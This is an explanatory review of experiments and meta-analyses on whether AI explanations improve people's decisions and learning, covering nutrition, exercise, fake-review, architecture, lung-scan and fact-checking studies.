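A fraud label usually records an event, such as a cardholder disputing a charge, but the benchmark in the MIT Solve experiment is a set of expert opinions, because nobody could say in 2024 which health projects would succeed. Those opinions are reasonable evidence of whether a proposal deserved an expert's time, which was part of what screeners had to decide, but much weaker evidence of which projects would improve anyone's health. According to the 2025 abstract, persuasive reasons may filter out "transformative innovations", but the panel's opinions can't establish that, because experts may also undervalue unconventional ideas.

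A panel of four is also small. Suppose each expert independently judges a proposal correctly three times out of four. At least three experts would be right on 74% of proposals, at least three would be wrong on 5%, and the panel would split evenly on the other 21%. With 48 proposals, there would be about ten ties, and the rule for breaking them could noticeably change the results. For example, if ties counted as passes, rejecting those proposals would count as a mistake.

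The 3,002 decisions don't solve this problem, because they all concern the same 48 proposals. Each proposal received about 63 decisions, and changing its benchmark label would reverse which of them counted as correct. There is even less evidence on false negatives. GPT-4 recommended rejecting only 28 proposals, and its reasons could have led screeners to a wrong rejection only on those of the 28 that the experts would have passed.

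Random mistakes by the panel would tend to hide differences between the displays, since the same benchmark applies to all of them. A panel that was too strict or too lenient would be a bigger problem, because screeners who saw written reasons passed the fewest proposals. A lenient panel would therefore make the reasons look harmful, and a strict one would make them look useful. Repeating the analysis with each expert's verdicts separately and with different rules for ties would test for this.

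Even a perfect benchmark would not measure how much each kind of mistake matters. Rejecting a good proposal ends its chances, while passing a weak one only takes some of a judge's time, because later rounds can still reject it. If losing a good proposal were ten times as bad as passing a weak one, screeners should pass anything with more than about a 9% chance of being good, and the extra rejections would probably do more harm than good. MIT Solve might set the ratio lower if it had too few judges for the proposals that got through.

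According to Okoone, the researchers suggest that written reasons could be useful where caution is valuable, including in fraud detection. The fraud analysts' results are a reason to test that first, because SHAP and LIME explanations made them less cautious. They blocked significantly fewer orders with those explanations than with the score alone (p = 0.03).

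## Nutrition choices: better decisions now without learning for later

A fraud analyst who reads hundreds of explanations may learn something about fraud from them and make better decisions when the software is down. To measure this later benefit, the explanations' training value, researchers have to take the AI away and test people again. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) used simple questions about food to measure both the immediate effect of AI help and what people learned from it.

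### Three questions about each fact

Participants looked at pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Everyone answered three questions on each of eight facts: one before any help, one with help, and one after the help was removed. The 24 questions appeared in random order.

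The researchers randomly assigned each person's eight facts to three conditions, which differed only in the middle question. For some facts, participants answered and then learned only whether they were right. For others, they also read a one-line explanation after answering. For the rest, they had help from the "Meal Assistant", a simulated AI, and did not learn whether they were right. The Meal Assistant's explanations had the same wording as those given as feedback.

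Comparing the middle answers with the first ones gives the immediate benefit, and comparing the last answers with the first ones gives the learning. Gajos and Mamykina express both as *normalized change*, the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved:

normalized change = (later score − first score) ÷ (1 − first score)

If the score falls, the divisor is the first score instead. Suppose someone answers one of three questions correctly before help, all three with help, and two afterwards. Their immediate benefit is (1 − 1/3) ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1, because they reached a perfect score with help. Their learning is (2/3 − 1/3) ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 0.5, because they kept only half of that gain afterwards.

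This measure weights gains and losses unequally. Rising from two right answers to three scores 1, while falling from three to two scores only −1/3. Someone who learned nothing and had a steady 70% chance of getting each question right would therefore average about 0.12 over many such tests. Learning scores should therefore be compared with the score for facts for which people were told only whether they were right, rather than with zero.

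### With and without a recommendation

In the first experiment, the Meal Assistant showed 251 people its recommendation and explanation from the start. In the second, 268 people answered first, then saw both and could change their answer. In the third, 221 people saw the explanation without a recommendation and had to work out the answer themselves. The first figure in each cell is the immediate benefit and the second is learning.

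| Help from the Meal Assistant | Told only right or wrong | Explanation after answering | Meal Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.167 / 0.189 | 0.158 / 0.325 | 0.341 / 0.206 |
| Own answer first, then both | 0.110 / 0.157 | 0.178 / 0.354 | 0.391 / 0.121 |
| Explanation only | 0.158 / 0.138 | 0.144 / 0.320 | 0.422 / 0.342 |

People gave better answers while they had any of the three kinds of help. But when the help included a recommendation, they learned no more than they did from hearing whether they were right. This was true even when they answered first, although Gajos and Mamykina had expected that to make a difference. People learned significantly more from the explanation alone (p = 0.0007), about as much as they did from explanations after answering. The researchers repeated this third experiment with about 300 new people and found all the same significant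 differences, at similar sizes.

The explanations could teach people something. In the first experiment, people learned more when they read the same one-sentence explanation after answering than when they read it beside a recommendation (p = 0.02).

The first experiment doesn't rule out a small gain in learning, though. By a rough estimate from the published test statistics, the recommendation and explanation together could have added up to about 0.11 to learning, only about half of the 0.204 that the explanation alone added in the third experiment.

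The researchers tested explanations with and without a recommendation in separate experiments. The participants also differed, since most in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers and most in the third were paid Mechanical Turk workers. The replication used only volunteers and gave the same result, so the change in participants probably doesn't explain the difference. No condition gave a recommendation alone, so the experiments can't show how much of the immediate benefit in the first two came from the explanation.

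### Why a recommendation might prevent learning

Gajos and Mamykina think that people learn from reasons when they have to draw the conclusion themselves. Someone who reads only that avocados are a significant source of fat has to look for the avocado and connect it with the question, a step they can skip if they also see "choose the meal on the left". The idea came partly from an earlier navigation experiment in which one group saw their position on a map and another also saw arrows showing where to turn. The groups found their way equally well, but the one without arrows learned more about the area.

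This account fits the results, but the researchers did not measure how hard people thought. They inferred mental effort from how much people learned, which is also what the effort is supposed to explain. A simpler possibility is that people read the AI's explanation more carefully when they had no other help. The screen may have encouraged this, because green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended answer otherwise. Gajos and Mamykina doubt that the arrows mattered much, since people also learned from explanations shown after they had answered, which had no arrows.

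There is some evidence that people skim explanations when they already agree with the AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 87% of the participants who came across an attention test inside an explanation failed it. The test appeared only on the easiest question, where every participant's first choice matched the AI's. But the researchers concluded that the test was too hard to notice, so the figure exaggerates how little people read.

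It is also unclear why answering first did not help. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may pay less attention to information from an AI than from human experts. Their third experiment is evidence against this, because people learned from the Meal Assistant's explanations once the recommendation was removed. They also suggest that people may have simply accepted or rejected the recommended answer without combining the explanation with what they already knew.

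Leaving out the recommendation did not seem to make people's immediate answers worse, but they had only two meals to choose from, so the explanation nearly revealed the answer. A doctor with a dozen possible treatments would find it much harder to work out which one a single fact supported. The Meal Assistant was also always right, although participants read that it was right only most of the time. This strengthens the finding that people did not learn from recommendations, because even perfect advice did not help them learn, but the study does not show how people would use explanations from an AI that makes mistakes.

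The median participant finished the study in six minutes, so the test of learning came minutes after the help, and nothing important depended on the answers. Among people given explanations alone, those who enjoy effortful thinking (a high need for cognition) learned more, scoring 0.388 compared with 0.255 for everyone else (p = 0.02). Gajos and Mamykina worry that such a design could widen existing gaps between people.

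### Explanations from an AI that makes mistakes

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested explanations without recommendations, using an AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. The AI favoured the better set on 11 of 15 questions. On the other four, its explanation was true but irrelevant. For example, it might favour running for someone who wanted to become more flexible, because running was as intense as the person could manage.

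The main experiment had 964 people in six groups, including one that saw only explanations and one that saw recommendations with explanations. Among people with a low need for cognition, those who saw only explanations did better on later unaided questions (p = 0.04) but also followed the AI more often when it was wrong (p = 0.04). Neither difference appeared among people with a high need for cognition, the reverse of the pattern in the nutrition experiments. Learning did not differ significantly across the six groups overall, so the gain in one half of the participants is weak evidence.

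The rise in overreliance is still a warning that making people think harder may increase learning without protecting them from the AI's mistakes. A person can work out which answer an explanation supports, learn a true fact about running and still choose the wrong exercises. In the team's smaller first experiment, with 316 people, there was almost no correlation between how much people learned and how often they followed bad advice (r = 0.008). Every explanation in the study was true, so the results don't show what people would learn from false ones.

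The team also used past participants' data to train an algorithm that chose what kind of help to show on each question. In both experiments, people made more accurate decisions with the version tuned for accuracy than when they always saw a recommendation and an explanation, largely because it withheld help when the AI was wrong. The researchers had given the algorithm this information in advance, whereas a real tool would have to estimate it. Learning was harder to improve, and the version tuned for it beat the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among people with a low need for cognition.

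### Answering a likely mistake

Professional tools usually have to show a recommendation. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, kept the recommendation and changed the explanation. A contrastive explanation gives reasons for choosing one option over another. Theirs compared the AI's recommendation with the answer a person would probably have given.

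One fictional character in the study, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI recommends pilates. In the ordinary explanation, participants read that pilates suits her fitness, her goals and her preference for indoor group activities. In the contrastive explanation, they read that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility.

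To produce these explanations, the researchers fitted two scoring models, one to an exercise expert's choices and one to choices by members of the public. Both rate how well an exercise matches a person's fitness, goals and preferences, but they give these points different weights. The public's model predicts the likely human answer. A program then compares that answer with the AI's recommendation on each point:

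advantage = expert's weight × (fit of the AI's choice − fit of the likely human choice)

A positive result favours the AI's choice, and a negative one favours the human choice. The program drops any point on which the two are equal, and GPT-4 turns the rest into prose.

The experiment had 628 people in five groups. Everyone chose the best of seven exercises for each of five characters without help, then for 14 more with the type of help assigned to their group, and finally for another five without help. The AI was right on 10 of the 14. The table shows people's accuracy on the last five characters, adjusted for how they did on the first five, and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

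| Help on the middle questions | Later accuracy without help | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% | 58% |

People who saw the AI's choice contrasted with the predicted answer were 8 percentage points more accurate afterwards than people who saw ordinary explanations (p = 0.02). On a five-question test, that is less than half a question per person. The contrasting explanations improved learning without measurably lowering accuracy while people had help (56% and 58% in the two groups), but they did not reduce overreliance.

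The way the researchers simulated mistakes may explain the lack of effect on overreliance. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the wrong answer people were most likely to choose, and the explanation contrasted this with another wrong answer. Participants with any kind of AI help answered only 14% of these questions correctly, compared with 29% for people without AI.

It is less certain that the gain came from anticipating people's mistakes. People learned more from contrasts with the predicted answer than from contrasts with a random one, but the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.09). If the match with a person's own thinking matters, people whose actual first answer was discussed should have learned the most. They scored slightly, but not significantly, below the group that saw predicted answers. Part of the reason may be that they saw an ordinary explanation whenever their first answer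 agreed with the AI's.

The comparison with no AI is also less reliable than the comparisons among the AI groups. The researchers dropped people who had scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but only from the groups with AI. Removing these weak participants makes AI help look better for learning than it was. Again, no group received a recommendation alone, so the study can't show whether people learned anything from ordinary explanations that they wouldn't have learned from the recommendation.

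This time, need for cognition made no significant difference to how much people learned from contrastive explanations, but open-mindedness did. People who readily consider other views scored 52% after seeing contrasts with the predicted answer, compared with 42% for the rest (p = 0.01). The results for need for cognition differed across all three studies, so it looks like a poor basis for deciding who should see which explanation.

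How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned, so a questionnaire can't replace a test taken without AI help. A later experiment, *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), found that contrastive explanations of a software agent's behaviour increased people's trust and their ratings of how well they understood the agent. The experiment did not test whether they had gained any skill.

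### Ten days and four weeks later

The nutrition and exercise studies both tested people in the same session in which they received help. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, also tested people ten days later. They randomly assigned people to three groups. One group checked claims with an AI system that presented evidence but no verdict, another used a system that gave a verdict with supporting evidence, and the third read unrelated news. Both AI systems greatly improved accuracy while people were using them. Ten days later, without the AI, neither AI group was better at judging new claims than the group that had read the news.

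This result weakens the idea that withholding the answer is enough to make people learn. The display without a verdict resembled the evidence-only one that helped Jain and colleagues' raters while it was on the screen. Another group, which had searched for evidence themselves with only written guidance, kept a large advantage on new claims after ten days. But the researchers added that group in a second phase of the study, so its members may have differed from the others in ways that affected their scores. The full study had 961 participants.

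Besides the delay, the nutrition experiments differ in what people had to learn. Remembering that avocados are fatty is enough to answer another question about avocados, but checking a new claim requires a method. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of asking whether the people in a study are the people a claim is about, a rule that works on any topic. The Meal Assistant taught people individual facts, so its success is only weak evidence that explanations can teach such rules.

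*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reported a loss of skill in a month-long study of people discussing news with an AI. People were 21 points more accurate with the AI, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items right after a session had fallen by 15.3 points. Their unaided accuracy before each session did not change significantly, which makes a lasting loss less likely. As *Verification Learning Theory* points out, the study had no comparison group, so tiredness or harder items could also explain the fall.

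Randomised experiments from 2026 suggest that AI help can slow learning without reversing it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with or without access to an AI, then alone again. Average scores rose by 1.95 among people without AI, 1.66 among those for whom AI was expensive to use and 1.32 among those for whom it was cheap. The evidence for a difference was weak (p < 0.10 on a one-sided test).

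*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) used fraction problems and removed the AI before the last three. He, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Tool and Trainer?* that people who had used the AI then did worse and gave up more easily, mainly if they had asked it for direct solutions. But people chose what to ask, so those who wanted solutions may have been less able or less motivated to begin with.

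In He and colleagues' own experiments with 576 medical novices, by contrast, those who had AI help while learning to diagnose lung cancer from scans were later more accurate when working without it. The researchers suggest that AI harms learning when it supplies a complete answer, especially before people have tried the problem themselves. The nutrition experiments support the point about complete answers, but people who tried each question first learned no more from the Meal Assistant's advice than people who saw it straight away.

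## Separating what explanations teach from what they do during use

In the nutrition and exercise experiments, people learned while making decisions with the AI's help. A company could instead use explanations to train its staff before they make any real decisions, and then either keep the explanations on the screen or remove them. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tested people under both arrangements.

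### Tutorials on fake hotel reviews

Participants judged whether reviews of 20 Chicago hotels were genuine or written by people who had only imagined a stay. A simple model, which adds up a weight for each word, classified 86.3% of the reviews correctly. It counted the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review, because people inventing a stay tend to name the city instead of a specific place.

The researchers made two kinds of tutorial. One listed guidelines from scientific papers, for example that genuine reviews are more specific about the layout of a room. The other contained ten example reviews. Participants judged each one, then saw the true answer, the model's answer and the ten most influential words, coloured green for genuine or red for fake.

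Each of three experiments had 480 people in six groups. After any tutorial, everyone judged 20 new reviews.

| Experiment | Tutorial | Live help while judging | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, guidelines, examples or both | None | About 60% after a tutorial, lower without one |
| 2 | Guidelines and examples for everyone | None, or one of five kinds | About 60% with no help, about 70% with coloured words |
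| 3 | None or examples | Highlighted words for everyone | Higher with a tutorial than without |

The tutorials helped only a little. In the first experiment, every tutorial group did better than the untrained group, but the difference was significant only for the groups given guidelines alone or randomly chosen examples. Participants' opinions did not reliably show which tutorials had helped. About 90% of those who received both guidelines and examples found them useful, the highest share for any tutorial, but that tutorial's benefit was not significant (p = 0.10).

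Live help made a bigger difference. Among people who had taken the same tutorial, coloured words raised accuracy by about 10 points. Adding the model's answer did not significantly increase accuracy further, perhaps because a review full of red words already indicates the answer. Highlighting in a single colour, which hid whether a word pointed to genuine or fake, had no significant effect (p = 0.67). Some of the benefit of the coloured words may therefore have come from the recommendation they implied.

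In the third experiment, the tutorial helped people (p < 0.001), but they all had live highlights as well, so the experiment can't show whether the tutorial taught them to judge reviews or to read the highlights. Lai and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had seen examples. Seven had only memorised words or matched patterns, and all 12 were confused about why particular words mattered.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

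In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested what people learn when an AI's answer is right but its explanation is wrong. The AI had classified all the tutorial examples correctly.

The 160 participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six buildings alone, twelve with the help assigned to their group, and six more alone. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and its recommendations were always right. The wrong explanations described features of a style other than the one recommended.

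At the end, participants described and explained each style in their own words. A language model graded their answers against correct descriptions, and its grades agreed well with those of two human graders. The last column shows this reasoning score as a percentage of the maximum.

| Help with the twelve buildings | Accuracy with help | Accuracy alone afterwards | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
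| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Recommendation only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Recommendation and right explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Recommendation and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People who had read wrong explanations scored 7.8 points lower on reasoning than people who had seen only the recommendation (p = 0.046). They also scored lower than the other two groups, but those gaps could be due to chance.

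Scoring only the decisions people made with the AI would have shown just part of this harm. With the AI's help, people given wrong explanations were 6.5 points less accurate than people given right ones (p = 0.02). But they were almost as accurate as people given the recommendation alone, and 25 points more accurate than people without AI, because anyone who followed the recommendation got the building right, whatever they believed about its style.

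*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) argues that studies of wrong explanations usually measure how accurate people are when using the AI, and that this accuracy can fall because people trust the AI less rather than because they understand less. This objection applies less to the reasoning score, because participants described the styles without a recommendation to accept or reject.

The evidence that wrong explanations reduced unaided accuracy is much weaker, although the paper's abstract describes impaired "procedural knowledge". Spitzer and colleagues predicted this effect, but their tests did not support the prediction. People given wrong explanations scored 2.1 points below those given only the recommendation (p = 0.36) and 9.2 points below those given correct explanations (p = 0.085).

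The groups also started at different levels. Compared with their first six buildings, people improved by 13.8 points with the recommendation alone, 13.7 with right explanations and 11.2 with wrong ones. By this measure, people learned no more with right explanations than with the recommendation alone. Six buildings are a noisy baseline, so the comparison may overcorrect for the different starting points. But it is a reason not to treat the 72.5% as proof that right explanations teach.

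### Varying practice and use separately

Researchers need four groups to separate the value of explanations in training from their value during use. Each person practises with or without explanations, then works on new cases with or without them. Everyone sees the AI's recommendation in both phases, so the groups differ only in the explanations. The table gives invented accuracies for the second phase, with a letter for each group.

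| | No explanations during use | Explanations during use |
|---|---|---|
| **No explanations in practice** | N (neither) = 70% | U (use only) = 74% |
| **Explanations in practice** | P (practice only) = 76% | B (both) = 75% |

Each effect is a difference between two groups:

- use-time effect for untrained people = U − N = 74 − 70 = +4
- use-time effect for trained people = B − P = 75 − 76 = −1
- training effect without explanations during use = P − N = 76 − 70 = +6
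- training effect with explanations during use = B − U = 75 − 74 = +1

The interaction is the amount by which training changes the use-time effect:

interaction = (B − P) − (U − N) = −1 − 4 = −5

If the interaction were zero, the two benefits would add up, and people with both would score 70 + 4 + 6 = 80%. They score 75%, five points less. Trained people may already know most of what the explanations could tell them, so they gain little from reading them but can still be misled by a bad one. A similar effect may explain why the practised fact-checkers no longer measurably benefited from seeing the AI's evidence.

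A study that compared only "both" with "neither" would find a gain of 5 points but could not show where it came from. The gain would be the same whether it came entirely from practice with explanations (N = 70, U = 70, P = 75, B = 75) or entirely from live explanations (N = 70, U = 75, P = 70, B = 75). A company could remove the explanations after training in the first case and skip the training in the second. In the worked example, the company should train people with explanations, then turn the explanations off for everyone except those who missed the training.

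The average effect of explanations during use, +1.5 points, would also be misleading because it seems to support showing them to everyone, although trained people perform slightly worse with them.

After the second phase, everyone takes a test on new cases with no recommendation or explanation, and another weeks or months later to check whether what they learned lasts. The training effect of 6 points could mean that people learned the task, or only that they learned when this AI tends to be wrong, which is useful only while they have that AI. *Verification Learning Theory* proposes testing people months later on topics they did not practise.

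People can also learn during the use phase, so their scores on the unaided tests reflect both practice and use. In an experiment by He and colleagues, medical trainees who had AI help with their first 15 lung scans got 87.7% of the next 15 right without it, compared with 77.8% for trainees who worked alone throughout. Researchers therefore need to compare all four groups on the unaided tests.

The main drawback of this design is that it needs many people. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, about what chance alone produces on a 20-question test, an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point interaction would require about 125 people per group. Detecting the 1-point loss among trained people with the same probability would require nearly 1,600 per group.

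### A real experiment with four groups

Another experiment, by He and colleagues, split 336 trainees into four groups but varied AI help as a whole rather than explanations alone. All the trainees attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases. In half of the workshops, the AI outlined the suspicious spot on each scan, estimated the chance of cancer and listed seven measurements. The trainees then diagnosed 30 scans with or without the AI, which was right on 25 of them.

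| | No AI during diagnosis | AI during diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI in training** | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| **AI in training** | 71.0% | 81.3% |

AI help during diagnosis added 7.7 points for trainees taught without AI help and 10.3 points for those taught with it. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that this 2.6-point difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that training with AI help made it less useful during diagnosis.

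Trainees taught with the AI seem to have used its advice better. They rejected 15.5% of its correct diagnoses, while the other trainees rejected 22.8%. Both groups rejected about two thirds of its wrong diagnoses.

In the other experiment, He and colleagues also came closer to testing explanations. Some trainees had a workshop in which the AI showed the location of the spot and the chance of cancer but not the other measurements. They later scored 82.4% unaided, compared with 77.8% for trainees taught without AI, so they learned something without the fuller explanation.

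The researchers describe this benefit as smaller than the one from the fuller workshop, but the accuracy gains do not show that. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points here and by 3.2 points with the fuller workshop, and the two gains were measured on different sets of scans. To find out what the measurements added, researchers would need to teach trainees with and without them in the same experiment.

### What else could produce the difference

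Explanations take time to read, so people who see them either practise for longer or get through fewer cases. AI help can instead shorten practice. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and what they learned from them, and the shorter study time could account for some of the lost learning.

In pilot tests for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), programmers with AI completed more of the five tasks, so they saw more of the material covered in the quiz. The researchers then cut the number of tasks to two. To avoid a similar problem in a study of explanations, everyone could practise on the same cases, and the group without explanations could review those cases during the time the other group spends reading explanations.

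Dropout can make a weak method look good. Suppose 100 people would average 60% on the final test, but 20 who would have scored 40% leave early. The remaining 80 will average 65%, even though nobody has learned more. The risk is greater if one kind of help makes people give up more easily, as 10 to 15 minutes of AI help did in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Researchers should report how many people left each group and check whether the result still holds if they assume those people would have scored badly.

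People also learn from practice and feedback without any explanation. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, everyone saw the correct solution after each logic puzzle. The 75 people who never asked the AI for help improved from 2.03 to 3.86 correctly placed objects per minute. Researchers who only compared performance before and after people received explanations could easily mistake an improvement like that for an effect of the explanations.

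The fake-review tutorials have this weakness too. People who studied examples practised on ten reviews and learned the true answers, while the untrained group did neither. The guidelines included no answers and worked about as well, which is some evidence that feedback was not the only thing that helped. A fair comparison would give both groups the same examples and answers but show the highlighted words to only one.

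People may also learn the AI's errors instead of the task. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) gave people a simulated medical task with help from a biased AI. After the AI was removed, participants kept making the same errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, the AI was wrong about one kind of tissue sample, and the researchers measured this effect by counting people's errors on new samples of that kind after removing the AI. Telling people that the AI could be wrong made them less likely to pick up its bias. Both studies concern biased recommendations, but a misleading explanation could plausibly have the same effect.

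People who have learned only a shortcut from the AI can appear skilled on an ordinary unaided test. The test reviews in Lai and colleagues' experiments came from the same 20 hotels as the tutorials, so someone who had learned just that "Chicago" suggests a fake would have scored better. That shortcut could fail on reviews of New York hotels, where a guest who mentions Chicago may be making a genuine comparison. The unaided test should therefore include cases where the AI's shortcuts fail.

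Shared habits also make second opinions less useful. He and colleagues calculated how accurate majority votes by groups of three trainees would be when the trainees worked without AI. For trainees taught with the AI, the vote was 6.4 points less accurate than it would have been if their errors were independent, compared with 5.1 points for those taught without it.

Some participants assigned to work without AI use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% did, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. A delayed test taken at home would be especially hard to monitor, and secret AI use by either group could hide a real difference in skill.

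### Skill at work: explanations or AI help in general?

Shen and Tamkin's main experiment tested AI help in general. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using an unfamiliar code library. Half had access to a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01), which is about 15 percentage points, though the paper gives the gap as 17%. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group was not significantly faster. The biggest gap was on debugging questions, possibly because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measured what people had just learned, not whether experienced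 programmers lose existing skills.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on what people asked the assistant for. Twelve people asked about concepts or wanted explanations along with their code, and their subgroups averaged 65% to 86%. Another twelve mostly had the AI write or fix the code, and their subgroups averaged 24% to 39%. But people chose how to use the assistant, and more curious or capable people may have been more likely to ask why the code worked. The subgroups also had only two to seven members each.

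*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Bianchi, Zou and Zhou, 2026) found a similar pattern in two studies of problem-solving games, with 139 and 111 people. Participants did better on their own afterwards when the AI had explained the state of the problem, and worse when it had told them the next move. These are also correlations, so they can't show that the explanations caused the better results.

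Larger trials of AI help have had mixed results. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in maths practice, but 17% worse on a later exam without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports that a version designed as a tutor partly reduced this harm. By contrast, *Verification Learning Theory* reports that management consultants who used GPT-4 for data-science tasks knew about as much afterwards as colleagues who had used ordinary online resources.

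Employers are unlikely to see such differences in their own records. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage data cover far more people than experiments but don't show what those people have learned. The registered trial *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* combines a field experiment with direct tests of skill. Junior and expert lawyers draft and criticise patent texts with and without AI, then do so again three months later. Raters judge the quality without knowing which texts involved AI. This trial, too, tests AI help as a whole rather than explanations separately.

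Fewer experiments have varied the explanations themselves, as the nutrition experiments and Buçinca and colleagues' study of contrastive explanations did. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), explanations considerably improved how well people classified images with the AI's help, but did not notably improve what they knew later. The explanations also made people more likely to repeat the AI's answers, even when those were wrong.

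## Comparing the studies: pooled results and differences in design

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The experiments use different scales, so researchers first divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. On a test where the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.1 means one percentage point.

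### Pooled effects on accuracy

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. Compared with the better of the two, the combination did worse by 0.54 where AI alone outperformed people, and better by 0.46 where people alone outperformed AI.

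Explanations seemed to make no difference to how well people performed with AI. The supplement to Vaccaro and colleagues' preprint reports that people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by an average of 0.25 in the 142 results with explanations and 0.21 in the 228 without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to give explanations less attention. That seems too strong, because the two sets of results come partly from different experiments with different tasks. The confidence interval around each average is also nearly 0.4 wide, so a small benefit would be easy to miss.

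Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, made the more relevant comparison, between people who saw explained advice and people who saw only the advice. Among 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 (p = 0.02), or about one percentage point on the test described above. Performance was 0.52 higher with explained advice than with no advice, so most of the benefit came from the advice itself.

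Even the average effect of 0.09 may be too high. The average was 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias, for example from dropping participants after random assignment, and 0.05 in those at low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06). The effects of factor lists, similar examples and counterfactuals (small changes to a case that would change the AI's answer) did not differ significantly.

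The first meta-analysis of this question, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), had found a similar benefit of 0.07 from only nine articles, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The two estimates are not independent, since they include some of the same studies.

An effect this small helps explain why individual experiments disagree. If the true benefit were 0.09 everywhere, about one in four experiments with 100 people per group would still find that explanations lowered accuracy. An experiment would need nearly 2,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. Raees and Papangelis found mixed results, as expected, in their review of appropriate reliance. Seven studies reported that interventions such as explanations helped, five that they did harm, and six that they had no clear effect.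 Twenty of the 22 studies they reviewed used novices.

Many studies can't be included in such averages. Haag excluded 82 reports because they had no suitable control group, and another 19 because people did not see explanations during the task. The pooled figure therefore covers only the value of explanations while people are using them, and leaves out decision time and later learning.

### What an average near zero can hide

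When an explanation has no average effect, people may have ignored it, or it may have changed many of their decisions, for better when the AI was right and for worse when it was wrong. These gains and losses cancel when the AI's accuracy equals the explanation's break-even accuracy. They nearly cancelled in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues. Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about as much when the AI was wrong, but changed overall accuracy by only 2.5 points.

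Experimenters usually decide how often the AI is wrong, so a pooled average partly reflects their choices. Haag could not test whether AI accuracy changed the benefit of explanations, because most studies either did not report the necessary figures or were too similar to each other. The pooled average of 0.09 is therefore a poor forecast for a particular tool whose accuracy is known.

A positive average must be interpreted with the same care. In the used-car experiment, written reasons raised the share of cases in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. The gain was 2.1 percentage points with a single verdict and 3.8 with separate verdicts from the photographs and specifications. Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that the reasons helped people tell right advice from wrong, because the effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between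 right and wrong advice (p = 0.39). The AI was right about three cars in four, so following it more often was enough to raise the share.

### Does it help to learn the right answer?

People may need to see how often good-sounding explanations accompany wrong answers before they can use explanations well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that only ten included feedback on the right answer. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together scored 0.31 below the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above it, though the interval around that figure runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

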